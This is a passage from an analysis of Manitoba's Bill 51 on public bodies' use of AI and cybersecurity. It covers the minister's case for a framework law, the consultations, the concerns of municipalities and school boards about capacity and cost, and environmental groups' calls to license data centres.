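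The Canadian Press' *Manitoba's largest hospital still working to recover from ransomware attack* (2026) reported that the hospital was still recovering a week later. It had called in experts and informed the police, but it was unclear whether the attackers had taken staff information, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Unclear if employee info compromised in HSC hack* (2026). A month after the attack, little more had become public, Sanders (2026) reported in *Transparency paramount after cyberattacks to prevent future breaches*. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, told Sanders that people should demand more communication after such attacks to make future ones less likely.

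The Act's definition of cybersecurity begins with "digital information" but also lists computers and networks, so it covers those that control the hospital's doors and ventilation. An attack like this one should therefore count as an incident that a regulation could require Shared Health to report.

The opposition blamed the government for ignoring an earlier warning. In December 2024, Auditor General Manitoba's *Auditor General releases 2 reports* (2024) reported that Shared Health had a plan and resources for responding to cyberattacks but needed to test the plan. The audit recommended annual exercises and more training for the response team, because Shared Health had not been rehearsing for events such as ransomware or data theft. After the attack, Health Minister Uzoma Asagwara said the government took the auditor's recommendations seriously, but did not say what Shared Health had done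 about them. Even if Shared Health had done nothing, that would not show that the government could have prevented the attack, because exercises mostly help an organization recover faster once attackers are inside.

A third case involved an organization that is probably outside the Act. In November 2024, the provincial department Manitoba Families reported that a cyber incident at one of its service providers had given someone unauthorized access to personal and health information about 1,361 residents. The residents were clients of a program for adults with intellectual disabilities. Manitoba Ombudsman, the independent office that oversees the province's privacy laws, investigated the incident and published the results in *Privacy Breach* (2026). Its *Investigation Report*, a summary of the case, describes the provider as a community organization that the department funded under a contract.

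Cabinet might be able to regulate such providers through their contracts, but the wording is ambiguous. Section 10(2)(e) allows rules about "procurement and contracts for services relating to cybersecurity". If "relating to cybersecurity" describes the services, the rules could cover a contract with a firm that monitors a network, but not a contract to care for people with disabilities. If it describes the rules, cabinet could require security terms in both contracts. Cabinet's general power over cybersecurity matters might allow this even under the narrower reading, but a regulation that dealt with the point directly would be safer.

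Public bodies already report some breaches under privacy law, but those reports concern personal information. They could leave out an attack that locked a hospital's doors without exposing anyone's records, so reports under the Act would add information about incidents like this.

The provincial government's own defences are mixed. Auditor General Manitoba's *Managing IT Security for Remote Access* (2024) found that the province patched devices for remote work securely and fixed security problems promptly, but that about 30% of provincial employees had not taken their mandatory security training. In a separate audit of cloud services, where outside companies store government data and run government systems, the office warned that weak oversight of those companies could put personal information and essential services at risk.

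### Why one Act covers both subjects

Moroz never gave a direct reason for putting AI and cybersecurity in the same Act. He came closest at second reading, when he said that AI brings new challenges for data protection and cybersecurity, and that people will not trust digital government unless it keeps their data safe. His department is responsible for both subjects, which is an administrative reason to combine them. Moroz also wanted Manitoba's approach to match those of other jurisdictions, and Ontario had already combined the two.

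AI and cybersecurity overlap. An AI system that uses residents' files to answer questions creates another way for those files to leak. AI also helps attackers. At the November 2025 hearing, Jim Maloway, an NDP MLA, said that break-ins that used to take days now took hours with AI, and called municipalities the weakest link. Tyson Shtykalo, the Auditor General, agreed with the premise and said that such changes were part of the reason for recommending a recognized set of controls.

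AI also changes cyber defence, because it can search software for flaws much faster than people can. This helps both the companies that fix software and the criminals who break into it. Once a company releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, then look for organizations that have not installed the fix. A town that updates its computers twice a year becomes an easier target, even if it has never used AI itself.

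A technical standard could set a deadline for installing urgent fixes. The minister would have to choose the deadline carefully, because updates sometimes break other software, and a hospital needs time to test them before installing them on the computers that run its wards. A small town might have little to test but nobody on staff who knows how to install the update.

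## Why the government passed a framework first

Moroz set out the government's case for Bill 51 at second reading on 14 April 2026. He told MLAs that the bill was "enabling in nature" and presented this as a strength.

### The minister's case

Moroz's main argument, according to the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's transcript, was that AI was changing so fast that any rigid rules MLAs wrote into the law that day would probably be in the wrong place very soon. He wanted a law that let the government make rules and then adjust them as the technology and its risks changed, which he called "nimbleness".

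A regulation is probably quicker to change than a law. If Manitoba had passed a detailed law in 2021 requiring public bodies to list every AI system they bought, it would not have covered the free chatbots that staff could open in a browser two years later. The government would have needed another bill to close that gap, and even Bill 51, which the opposition broadly supported, took almost eleven weeks.

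This is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a less convincing one for leaving out rules that don't depend on how the technology works. For example, a duty to tell people that software helped decide their application for income support would make as much sense for a program from 1995 as for a language model.

Manitoba has written more direct rules on AI elsewhere. Bill 49 restricts personalized algorithmic pricing, and the preamble to Bill 51 mentions another statute that protects people from the distribution of fake intimate images made with AI. But each of those laws deals with a particular practice, while Bill 51 has to cover everything from spam filters to software that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first, so one detailed rule would be much harder to write.

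Moroz also told the Assembly that in his years as a teacher he had watched social media, smartphones and "screens on every desk" enter the classroom without any control. He said much of this was beneficial, but it also led to mental health problems among young people, online bullying and anonymous hatred. He concluded that society needs tools to deal with such effects as they appear, because dealing with them afterwards is always harder. Sanders noted that Manitoba banned cellphones in classrooms only at the start of the 2024 school year. Lambert reported that Moroz repeated the comparison in Brandon in August and added that AI was far more pervasive than phones had been.

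The comparison with phones is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't clearly support a framework law. Governments may have been slow to restrict phones because people took years to agree that phones did harm, not because ministers lacked the power to act. If so, a framework law passed in 2008 would have gone unused for most of that time. Bill 51 removed one possible cause of delay, but the government still has to decide what the rules should be.

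The differences between public bodies are probably the most practical reason for a framework, though Moroz said less about them. When Wowchuk asked whether the government would help small municipalities that could not cope with complex requirements, Moroz acknowledged that capacity varied across the public sector and said his department was looking at ways to support them. A health authority may use AI to read X-rays, and a rule strict enough for that could be unreasonable for a village with two employees that may use nothing more advanced than email. Regulations can set different requirements for each, and cabinet can start with the bodies whose systems matter most.

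Moroz gave a separate reason for starting with the public sector, which was that government itself had to "set an example for others to follow". This is sensible, since the province already funds or oversees many of these bodies and can see how the rules work before it considers imposing similar ones on businesses. But Moroz also said that people across Manitoba had told him they were worried about their children and the future of work. A law about how town offices use AI does very little for a parent worried about a chatbot on a child's phone.

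The government wants the law to help people trust digital services and does not present it mainly as a restraint on AI. Moroz returned to the theme of trust a week later in a tribute to Mel Myers, a labour lawyer and the first chair of the Manitoba Human Rights Commission. The Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's *Debates and Proceedings* (2026) record Moroz saying that the goal was transparent, accountable systems grounded in rights, not "technology for its own sake".

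### Outside advice and existing rules

The day before second reading, the government issued a news release about a visit by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. The release, which the Manitoba Law Library summarized, said Moroz's department was studying recommendations from the province's Innovation and Productivity Task Force. It described the task force's report as guidance on building "an independent, value-added economy".

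This report probably did little to shape Bill 51. The government had introduced the bill four weeks earlier, and Moroz did not mention the task force in his second reading speech, though officials may have seen the recommendations before the bill was introduced. Advice about the economy could still affect the regulations, especially any on procurement. If every supplier has to pay for extensive testing, a large foreign company can absorb the cost more easily than a small firm in Winnipeg.

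Moroz pointed to approaches in other jurisdictions and to two existing Manitoba laws. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act covers records and personal information held by public bodies, and the Personal Health Information Act covers health records. He said both laws must keep their key roles, but that AI required additional protections.

His speech did not mention any internal policy on how provincial employees may use AI. Such policies matter more than usual while the Act has no regulations, because they and privacy law may be the only guidance for a clerk who uses a free chatbot. An employer can change these policies very quickly, but they apply only to its own staff and may never be made public.

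### The debate in the Assembly

Second reading took about half an hour. After Moroz's speech, the rules allowed up to 15 minutes of questions, with 45 seconds for each question and each answer. Guenter and Wowchuk asked all eleven questions between them. Some were about the definition of AI, security breaches and ministerial directives. Others were about things the bill did not contain:

- Wowchuk asked why it did not create an independent oversight body. Moroz said that all options were on the table.
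- Wowchuk also asked what would happen to a municipality that broke the rules. Moroz did not want to "prejudge" what the consultations would produce.
- Guenter asked whether the legislation itself could set the deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which Moroz was not yet ready to choose.
- Guenter asked why the bill required a review of the regulations but not of the Act itself, given how quickly AI was changing. Moroz replied that the bill left room for regular reviews.

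In seven of his eleven answers, Moroz said that the matter depended on consultations or feedback still to come. He explained that, as minister, he might be tempted to take a much harder line than the public would tolerate, so he needed to know what people thought before deciding on the limits.

Only Guenter spoke in the debate that followed. He compared AI to the "unknown unknowns" of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, and said he understood the need to pass the law and then develop the regulations. But he was troubled by what he saw as a pattern of vague NDP bills that gave the government considerable authority. He said the Assembly's 57 members were each sent there by roughly 25,000 constituents to debate and vote on legislation. He argued that they could not do this properly if people whose names they did not know later wrote the important parts in regulations that never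 came before the Assembly.

Guenter's complaint is partly compatible with Moroz's argument. The Assembly could have left technical standards to the minister and still written into the bill a reporting deadline or a review of the Act. A requirement to review the Act every five years, for example, would not go out of date when a new kind of AI appeared, and if anything, rapid change makes such a review more useful.

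Despite these concerns, Guenter said the Progressive Conservatives "nominally" supported the bill. He called public disclosure, accountability frameworks and incident reporting "all great things". The Assembly then agreed to the motion without a recorded vote.

The committee met eight days later. The Legislative Assembly of Manitoba lists two written submissions on Bill 51, from the Association of Manitoba Municipalities and Manitoba Eco-Network. The Manitoba School Boards Association had also prepared a brief. On 28 April, after the committee had finished with the bill, the association wrote to Moroz that the committee's clerk had said members did not receive the brief "due to a technicality" (MSBA, 2026).

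### The consultations in March and August

The Manitoba government (2026) made its first announcement on 4 March, 13 days before it introduced Bill 51. It was launching provincewide consultations on the risks of AI, the protection of personal data, and digital threats to children and families. Moroz said that AI was advancing faster than most people realized and that the priority was protecting kids. These subjects are much broader than the bill, and the announcement could have applied equally to rules for social media companies or for businesses that sell chatbots.

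It is unclear how much consulting the government did over the next few months. On 14 April, almost six weeks after the announcement, Moroz told the Assembly that there had been many informal conversations with interested groups, but that the formal public process was only "about to get under way". He expected to set out the next steps within days. The public sessions took place in August.

At the end of July, Moroz announced two "public listening sessions". The government again invited people to talk about data security, children and AI together. *Government wants public input on use of AI* (Sanders, 2026) quoted him saying the government wanted to be "thoughtful" and "deliberate". The article also mentioned Kinew's plan, announced that spring, to ban social media for people under 16. That plan is separate from the Act, which does not regulate social media companies or children's accounts.

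The first session was at Brandon University on 10 August. Lambert reported that participants wanted protection from cybercriminals and from being tracked or monitored, and that some wanted to limit AI's role in people's lives. Moroz told them it was essential for people to be able to discuss what AI meant in a "Manitoba context".

Nutbean said the discussion focused on how the public sector should handle cybersecurity, privacy and its own use of AI, and thought later forums might take up the wider issues. So the Brandon session seems to have been mainly about the Act, although the invitation was broad.

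The second session, on 12 August, drew roughly 50 people to a community centre in the St. Vital area of Winnipeg. Attendees repeatedly raised concerns about how schools teach digital literacy and about websites' terms of service, according to *Meeting shines spotlight on internet safety* (Macintosh, 2026). Alan Campbell, a father of two and longtime school trustee, said the average person who clicks on "cookies" (small files that websites use to recognize visitors) has no idea what that means.

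A regulation under the Act could address only some of these concerns. It could limit how a city uses AI to monitor people, or require a health authority to protect its files better. It could also set conditions for a school division's AI software contracts, which might help with terms of service that pupils have no real choice about accepting. But it could not change what a private shopping site does with its visitors' data, and improving the digital literacy curriculum would be up to the education system.

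Moroz's department hired KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, to collect the feedback and write a report. Macintosh described the report as recommendations for future AI use and cybersecurity incident reporting in the public sector. These topics are much closer to the Act than to the wider concerns about children and private companies, and the department can use the recommendations when it writes the regulations.

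The weight the report deserves depends on how the department uses it. Fifty people who chose to spend a summer evening discussing AI can point out problems that officials have missed. For example, a trustee may know that teachers sign up for free classroom apps without asking anyone, and it takes only one person to raise that. But Moroz also wanted to learn how strict a set of rules the public would tolerate. People who attend such meetings are probably more worried about technology than their neighbours, so a survey of a random sample would be a better way to find that out.

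### Whether the consultation came too late

The order of events is awkward for a government that says rules should follow consultation. At second reading, Guenter asked what consultation the government had held with municipalities, school divisions and universities about the bill's cost and administrative burden. Moroz could point only to the informal conversations and the formal process still to come. The final vote took place three weeks later, and the Brandon session 14 weeks after that.

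The government replies that the consultation is about the regulations, which will contain most of the decisions that affect people. This is a reasonable but partial answer. The Act requires the minister to consult before making most regulations, so the public could still comment on them after the law passed. Passing the law first may also have made the August sessions more useful, because participants could discuss how the government should use specific powers instead of whether it should have any.

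The reply is weaker on matters the statute has already settled. Moroz told MLAs in April that a review of the Act and an independent oversight body were part of a "live conversation", but the bill then passed unamended, with neither. A participant in Brandon who wanted the legislature to review the whole Act every few years was therefore asking for a change to a ten-week-old law. The government could still make that change, but it would need another bill, the slow process the framework was meant to avoid.

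Passing the law in the spring had some advantages. Officials could plan the regulations knowing what powers they would have, and public bodies knew early that new duties were coming. The government also avoided the risk that other business would crowd out the bill in the fall. But it is hard to argue that the matter was too urgent to wait for the August sessions, since the Act still imposed no duties on anyone in late November.

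## What municipalities and school boards ask for

Two associations, one for municipalities and one for school boards, wrote to the province about Bill 51 in April 2026. Both supported its aims, and neither asked for an amendment. They were worried about how much the regulations would require, how soon, and who would pay.

Manitoba's universities, its health authorities and the City of Winnipeg do not seem to have taken a public position. None of them sent the committee a written submission, so the argument about capacity has come mostly from organizations that represent smaller bodies.

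### What municipalities want

In its letter of 21 April, the Association of Manitoba Municipalities welcomed "a clear, province-wide framework" for using technology safely. In its *Innovation and New Technology Policy Paper* (2025), written for a meeting with Moroz the previous July, the association had already suggested that standard procedures for responding to cyberattacks could help. It had also asked what had become of the province's AI strategy, and whether municipalities could have a training program like the $2 million one the province had set up for businesses.

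The association worried that Bill 51's requirements might become "complex, costly, and subject to change over time". The concern about change conflicts with Moroz's main argument for a framework law, that the government could keep adjusting the rules. Each adjustment burdens towns. An administrator who spends the winter writing an AI policy may have to rewrite it in the fall, and a three-year software contract may not allow for a new test in its second year. Cabinet could reduce this problem by changing the rules on one fixed date a year, except in emergencies.

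The association asked for a flexible approach that takes account of what different public bodies do and can manage. It also asked Moroz's department to work closely with the Department of Municipal and Northern Relations, which had promised guidance on cybersecurity after the Auditor General's 2025 report. Without coordination, the two departments could give a village different lists of security measures.

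### What school boards want

The Manitoba School Boards Association (2026), which represents the province's 37 elected school boards and the board of a technical institute, sent Moroz a longer list on 28 April. It asked for:

- standards written for schools, because AI in a classroom differs from AI in policing or health care
- requirements scaled to the risk and the setting
- no blanket bans, and no rigid technical rules that would soon be obsolete
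- guidance and training ahead of enforcement
- purchasing rules that keep divisions from being locked in to one supplier
- stable funding, and enough time to buy equipment and to hire and train staff
- discussions with the association and the affected board before the minister issues a cybersecurity directive.

Cabinet and the minister could grant nearly all of these requests without amending the Act, since regulations can treat classes of bodies differently. But the Act does not require them to, and it does not commit any funding.

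The association wrote to Moroz that, as of a government summit in January 2026, school divisions were making little formal use of AI, and mainly for preparing correspondence. It said schools and colleges elsewhere in Canada and in the United States already used AI for translation, tutoring, marking, reviewing admissions documents and evaluating teachers.

The word "formal" leaves out what teachers and students do on their own. Macintosh's *Council of River Heights students has cabinet minister's ear* describes two student leaders at a Winnipeg high school who used AI tools to plan big projects and work through hard equations. They wanted schools to teach the technology instead of banning it.

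Schools' limited formal use of AI is a good reason to settle the rules for marking and admissions soon, while no division would have to dismantle a system its staff rely on. It might also suggest that schools need only light rules for now.

The request about bans is well founded. A ban on artistic or creative material, which the Act gives as an example, could stop a media teacher from generating a fake photograph to show a class how convincing one can be.

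About a third of the letter concerns elections. The association fears that fake audio and video could mislead voters and damage trust in local democracy, including school board elections. The Act can do little about such fakes because it covers only public bodies' own use of AI. Its cybersecurity rules might, however, help protect a voter list held by a public body.

### How far local autonomy should go

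The association wants regulations to defer to boards and to teachers' professional judgment on how schools use AI. Voters elect the boards, and a board in the far north may have good reasons to use a tool that a Winnipeg board would avoid. Municipalities can make a similar argument, and the provincial department that deals with them has already made it for them.

This argument is persuasive on teaching methods and which products to buy, but less so on what people are entitled to know. If software helps decide which children get extra reading support, parents in a small division have as much reason to be told about it as parents in a large one.

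The province already limits boards' autonomy in this area. *The Public Schools Amendment and Manitoba School Boards Association Amendment Act* (Manitoba Legislature, 2026), which received assent on the same day as Bill 51, requires every school's code of conduct to address the appropriate use of AI. It lets schools work out the details, and a regulation under Bill 51 could do the same.

The request for talks before a directive would be easy for the minister to meet. Directives are too slow for emergencies, so there should usually be time to ask a school division whether an order would break something. The division might know, for instance, that its bus-routing software can't run on the version of Windows the minister has in mind.

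### The security rules that insurance already imposes

School divisions already have to meet cybersecurity requirements through their insurance. The Manitoba School Boards Association runs a shared program, which its *Manitoba School Insurance (MSI)* page describes as a central body for members' property, liability and vehicle coverage. According to the association's letter, every division must review and complete the cybersecurity requirements each year, and must maintain security controls, incident response plans and measures to reduce risk. The requirements cover networks, servers, individual devices, databases of student and staff information, online learning platforms and public websites.

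Divisions also share some of the cost of each other's losses. The Manitoba School Boards Association's *Claims Reporting Protocol* (2023) describes common pools for property, liability and crime losses, which pay claims before outside insurers do. A division's contribution depends on its size, location and past claims. Divisions therefore have a financial reason to prevent such losses, whatever the province requires.

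The association fears that the Act will add duplicate or conflicting standards and a second reporting system. This could easily happen. After a theft of student records, a division might have to file one report with its insurer, another under privacy law and a third with the minister, while its few technicians are trying to restore the system. A single form sent to all three would avoid much of this duplication.

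The minister could also adopt the insurance requirements as the technical standard for schools, since the Act allows standards written by outside organizations. But these requirements mainly address losses the insurer might have to pay for. A leaked note about a child's family may do the child lasting harm without costing the insurer anything, so the minister would probably have to add privacy requirements.

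The quality of the existing rules is also hard to judge. The association calls them "industry-leading and highly rigorous", but as the insurer it is describing its own program. Its letter does not list the controls, identify who checks them or give the number of divisions that meet them.

The municipalities' association reported in its 2025 paper that unauthorized access to a widely used student information system had affected about 80% of Manitoba's school divisions. A division with excellent passwords and backups could still lose data this way, because the weakness was in a product that most divisions shared. Common terms for suppliers might reduce that risk more than another set of rules for each division.

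Insurance has raised security requirements for small public bodies elsewhere too. The Rural Municipalities of Alberta's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Insurance Requirements* (2024) told members in March that their cyber coverage would change on 1 November. That gave them about seven and a half months to prepare, which may be a useful guide for the transition period in a Manitoba regulation. Larger changes, such as hiring a specialist or replacing a server, could take a small school division longer.

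### How much capacity small bodies have

The associations say many of their members are short of staff, which is easiest to check for schools. Manitoba Education and Early Childhood Learning's *FRAME Report 2025/26 Budget* (2026) lists each division's budgeted staff and spending. The 36 divisions in its provincial totals budgeted for the equivalent of about 253 full-time information technology (IT) employees for roughly 192,000 pupils, and 13 of the divisions budgeted for three or fewer. These general IT staff repair laptops, run networks and train teachers, so the number of security specialists must be much smaller.

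| Division or district | Pupils | IT staff | IT budget | IT budget per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg | 28,553 | 31.8 | $12.0 million | $422 |
| Louis Riel | 17,249 | 20.0 | $7.8 million | $453 |
| Fort La Bosse | 1,529 | 1.0 | $516,000 | $338 |
| Flin Flon | 806 | 1.0 | $490,000 | $608 |
| Turtle River | 585 | 2.0 | $385,000 | $657 |
| Whiteshell (outside the totals) | 198 | 0.4 | $58,000 | $295 |

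Together, the thirteen divisions with the fewest technicians have more technicians per pupil than the province as a whole, with about one for every 650 pupils compared with one for every 760. Some of the smallest also spend well above the average of $416 per pupil on IT.

Complying with a rule is harder for small school divisions because much of the work does not shrink with the number of pupils. If a new regulation took half of one employee's time whether a division had 1,500 pupils or 28,000, it would take up under 2% of the Winnipeg division's IT staff time and half of Fort La Bosse's. When the only technician is on vacation, a duty to report an incident within a few hours might fall to someone who doesn't know what happened.

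Staff numbers understate what school divisions can do, because divisions also buy outside help. They budgeted about $21 million for outside IT services and about $18 million for the salaries of the technicians who support their schools. A small division could hire a firm to run its security program, but it would still need someone who could tell whether the firm was doing the work.

Less is known about the province's 137 municipalities. The Government of Manitoba's *Number of Residents Represented by Municipal Council*, which uses 2018 figures and leaves out Winnipeg and one northern district, shows that 108 of the other 135 had 5,000 people or fewer. Twenty-seven had at least one council member for every 200 residents. Municipalities this small are unlikely to have an IT department, but no published count of their technical staff has been found.

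Manitoba Municipal and Northern Relations asked every municipality about its IT assets and security practices in the *Baseline Cybersecurity Survey of Municipalities* (2026), with answers due by 31 August. The legislature therefore passed the Act before the government knew what most municipalities already had in place.

### What compliance might cost

Neither association gave Moroz a cost estimate, which would have been hard to produce without knowing the rules. Ontario's experience is of limited help because the province still has no AI regulations, so nobody can yet say what complying with them costs a school board. AMCTO, an association of Ontario municipal administrators, welcomed Ontario's similar bill for much the same reasons as its Manitoba counterpart. OPSBA (2024), which speaks for Ontario's public school boards, said that some of its members had dealt with cybersecurity problems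 that school year and that the province should fully fund any new requirements.

The nearest local figure comes from Winnipeg's Louis Riel School Division, whose *2025-2026 Budget Snapshot* lists cybersecurity among its additional spending. The order of the list suggests that the amount was $250,000, which is about 3% of the division's IT budget but would be almost half of Fort La Bosse's. A smaller division would need to spend less because it has fewer schools and devices, but its costs would not fall in proportion to its number of pupils.

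The province also limits what school divisions can spend on administration, a constraint their association did not mention. The cap is 2.7% of the budget for large divisions and somewhat more for small and northern ones. For 2025–26, Fort La Bosse budgeted only about $3,500 less than its cap, and two other divisions budgeted more than theirs. Divisions count most IT salaries as instruction, so the salary of a technician who protected school networks might not fall under the cap. The salary of a head office employee who wrote AI frameworks and filed reports probably would, and the government might need to exempt that work.

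The associations are right to bring up funding before the rules exist. If the province requires a new program without paying for it, a school division has to raise property taxes or cut other spending, most likely on teachers and classrooms.

### Why small bodies may need the rules most

A strong argument on the other side is that common minimum rules do the most good where defences are weakest. A large city or health authority would probably hire security staff without being told to, but a village might not think about security until it has lost money, as happened in Westlake-Gladstone.

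Small public bodies can also manage the most basic of the federal baseline controls. Setting up a second proof of identity for the town's bank account might take an afternoon, and a plan for responding to an attack can begin as a page of phone numbers. It would be hard to justify exempting any municipality from these two measures because of its size.

Until now the province has relied on encouragement. Its advisory service for municipalities confirmed to Auditor General Manitoba that it had given them no guidance on cybersecurity controls. Manitoba Municipal and Northern Relations then sent councils a copy of the federal controls with its bulletin *Auditor General Investigation Report* (2025) and encouraged them to review it. If the survey finds that a year later many towns still protect their bank accounts with only a password, the case for a binding rule will be much stronger.

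Small bodies must also judge AI products they did not build. *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, Brandusescu and van Geuns, 2026) found that local AI governance in Canada relies on outsourced systems. A village clerk would struggle to test a company's chatbot for bias or to negotiate the right to inspect it. Clear provincial rules could help the clerk, because the company would have to meet them to sell to anyone in Manitoba's public sector.

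If forty towns want the same chatbot, the province could also have one team test it and publish the results. Each town would then only have to check how it planned to use the chatbot. This would save far more effort than giving each town a simpler form.

The school boards ask for rules scaled to risk, which can conflict with scaling them to a division's size. Software that predicts which students will drop out can harm a student in Turtle River as badly as one in Winnipeg. If cabinet exempted small divisions, students there would have less protection only because of where they live. But applying the full rules to every use of AI could mean that the technician in Fort La Bosse spends weeks documenting a tool that drafts letters.

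A better approach would be to base the required safeguards on risk, and the time and help a body gets on its size. Turtle River would have to assess the dropout software before using it, but it could have an extra year to set up its wider program and use an assessment already done by a larger division. For letter-drafting tools, a short list of what staff may not paste in might be enough for every division.

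## What critics say the Act leaves out

The municipalities and school boards worried that the regulations would demand too much, but Manitoba Eco-Network, an environmental group, worried that they might not demand enough. In the group's submission to the committee, its policy director, Heather Fast, supported regulating public bodies' use of AI but concluded that Bill 51 would not guarantee responsible, transparent or accountable use.

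Few others have made this case. No member of the public spoke about Bill 51 when the committee met on 22 April, according to the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's transcript, although five spoke about other bills that evening. Unions, privacy advocates, Indigenous organizations and academics do not seem to have published statements on the Act either. As a result, no one seems to be raising some obvious questions, such as whether AI will replace office staff or who should control the information that health authorities hold about First Nations patients.

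### How much the text guarantees

Fast objected that the bill was full of things the government "may" or "could" decide later. For example, it required an accountability framework but did not list anything the framework had to contain. Fast also criticized the lack of enforcement mechanisms and the decision to proceed before the public consultation.

Fast is mostly right about the wording. All of the bill's duties on public bodies depend on regulations, which cabinet and the minister "may" make but do not have to, and there is no deadline. MLT Aikins notes that Ontario's similar law got its first regulations about 18 to 24 months after royal assent. At that pace, Manitoba's first regulations would arrive between December 2027 and June 2028.

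The Act places firmer duties on the minister, such as consulting the public and having each regulation reviewed, but they apply only if the government decides to act. A government that lost interest in AI could leave the Act unused without breaking it.

The Act could have been firmer with little extra text. Section 4 could have required every framework to name the person responsible for each AI system and describe how the public body tests it. Cabinet could still have added details for hospitals and exempted spam filters.

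Fast also complained that the Act's drafting moved the work from the public legislative process to "behind the closed doors of Cabinet". The duty to consult lets people comment on a proposed regulation, but they cannot watch ministers debate it.

### The environmental cost of using AI

AI systems run in data centres, which use electricity and often need water for cooling. Bill 51 does not mention energy, water or the climate. Fast wanted it to recognize the environmental effects of AI and require public bodies to consider them before using an AI tool.

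Cabinet could probably require environmental impact assessments without amending the Act, because section 10(1) lets it require impact assessments and does not limit what kinds of impact they cover. It could also use its power over procurement to make suppliers disclose how much electricity and water their systems use. Someone might object that the Act's purpose is transparent and accountable use of AI, not environmental protection, so an amendment would be safer.

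The duty would work best when a public body is choosing what to buy. A health authority comparing two systems that summarize patients' records, for example, could ask each company how much electricity a thousand summaries take and weigh the answer along with accuracy and price. A clerk deciding whether to draft one letter with a chatbot has no practical way to do this.

Fast also wanted the government to minimize its use of AI "unless necessary", especially generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other content. Fast argued in the submission that there are more than enough capable people to do the work. Cabinet could reduce AI use by limiting it to specified purposes.

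A literal test of necessity would rule out almost every use of AI, since staff can do tasks such as writing letters without it. The test also suits small public bodies poorly, because they report staff shortages. A milder rule might require a public body to record what problem an AI system is meant to solve and why a simpler method would not work.

Fast's argument for keeping human capacity within government is stronger and does not depend on how much electricity AI uses. If a welfare office replaces most of its caseworkers with software, it may have nobody left who can recognize a bad recommendation or take over when the system fails.

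### Licensing data centres

The Eco-Network was most concerned about the construction of data centres, which the Act cannot regulate when the builder is a private company. The group therefore asked for changes under The Environment Act.

That law requires some projects to have an environmental assessment and a licence before anyone builds or operates them. A regulation lists the types of project covered, according to the Government of Manitoba's *Environment and Climate Change* page. The regulation does not list data centres as a type.

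In 1991, a Manitoba judge decided that a mushroom farm did not count as a food processing plant and so was not on the list. The judge also held that the minister could not order an assessment of an unlisted project, even though both sides agreed that the farm could cause significant environmental harm. Manitoba Eco-Network and Climate Action Team's *Regulatory Oversight of AI Data Centres and AI Infrastructure* (2026), a letter to Kinew, Moroz and two other ministers, warns that data centres could escape assessment in the same way.

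The letter, dated 17 August, contained two requests. The first was to add data centres and cryptocurrency operations to the list, which would require only a new regulation. The second was to let the environment minister order an assessment of an unlisted project. That change would require a bill, but the Manitoba Law Reform Commission recommended it in 2015, and the federal minister already has a similar power.

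Under the groups' proposal, a data centre using five megawatts or more would be a Class 3 development, and a smaller one would be Class 2. According to OpenEI, the minister licenses Class 3 projects and a senior official licenses Class 2. Five megawatts is already the default threshold for a "large supply of power" in the law governing Manitoba Hydro.

The proposal also needs a minimum power threshold. The groups borrowed a definition of "data centre" from the province's electricity law but dropped the condition that the facility need a large supply of power. Without that condition, the definition could include a hospital's server room. Ontario has proposed charging higher electricity rates to data centres that use more than one megawatt, according to BetaKit's *Here’s how every Canadian province and territory is governing data centres*. A similar threshold in Manitoba would exclude ordinary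 server rooms.

The groups' main example is Bell Canada's plan to turn a former pea and canola protein plant near Winnipeg into an AI data centre. The plant needed an assessment and a licence, but it is unclear whether the data centre will. The old licence has conditions on canola oil and acidity in the wastewater, but none on the chemicals that some cooling systems release. The groups did not know how Bell would cool the computers, so it may not need those chemicals. An assessment would establish this before construction.

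On 4 June, three days after Bill 51 became law, Kinew announced that a much larger data centre southeast of Winnipeg would not go ahead. Global News reported that the developers wanted to power it mostly with natural gas turbines. Kinew saw "a big threat to the environment and not much benefit to the economy".

The province could refuse the project because it controls the electricity supply. *The Manitoba Hydro Amendment Act* (Legislative Assembly of Manitoba, 2025) lets the utility turn down some requests for power, and regulations rank large requests by priority. The Eco-Network and the Climate Action Team said the government had relied on this ranking. They welcomed the decision but argued that rules about power supply cannot replace an environmental assessment. A future government could give high priority to a similar project, which might then go ahead with no required study of its effect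 on groundwater.

*Saying ‘no’ to AI data centre a huge win for Manitoba* (Sinclair, 2026) contrasts Kinew's refusal with Alberta's decision to exempt a 700-acre data centre project from provincial environmental assessment. Neither government based its decision on a full assessment.

There are reasonable objections to licensing. Clement (2026), in *AI data centres and public benefit*, argued that the concerns about water lack perspective, since a typical golf course uses about 300,000 gallons a day in summer. The Eco-Network and the Climate Action Team wrote that a single data centre can use up to 5 million gallons a day, about as much as 17 such golf courses. That is an upper limit, though, and neither figure is an estimate for a particular project in Manitoba. The golf course comparison is also a weak argument against licensing, because the protein plant needed a licence even though it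 expected to use less water than the golf course, at most 800,000 litres a day.

A better objection is that other rules already apply. The Government of Alberta points out that a data centre may need approvals under water and utility laws even if it does not need an environmental assessment. The same is probably true in Manitoba, especially for a project with its own gas turbines. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault also found that no Canadian jurisdiction had environmental regulations specifically for data centres, so Manitoba is not unusual in lacking them. But an Alberta official can order an assessment when a project's effects are uncertain, while Manitoba's minister cannot order one for an unlisted project.

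Even with both changes, licensing would cover only part of the environmental cost that Fast described to the committee. Many of the AI tools that Manitoba's public bodies use probably run in data centres outside the province, where its licences do not apply.

### Dependence on private technology companies

Nutbean was worried about who controls the technology that public services depend on. In August, after attending the consultation session in Brandon, Nutbean wrote that rethinking how government adopts technology may be crucial to democracy as government operations move towards "AI agency and control".

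Suppose a city uses one company's AI system to rank applications for social housing. Five years later, the city's records are in the company's format and the employees who used to rank applications have left. If the company doubles the price or changes how the system ranks people, the city may have to accept it, even if voters elect a new council.

The Act partly addresses this by letting cabinet regulate procurement and contracts. MLT Aikins advises suppliers to prepare for requirements about ending a contract, including the return or deletion of data. It also advises public bodies to check whether their contracts cover changes to AI systems. Such terms would make it easier for the city to leave a supplier, if another could do the work. They would help less with free tools, because a town whose clerk uses a free chatbot usually has to accept the company's standard terms.

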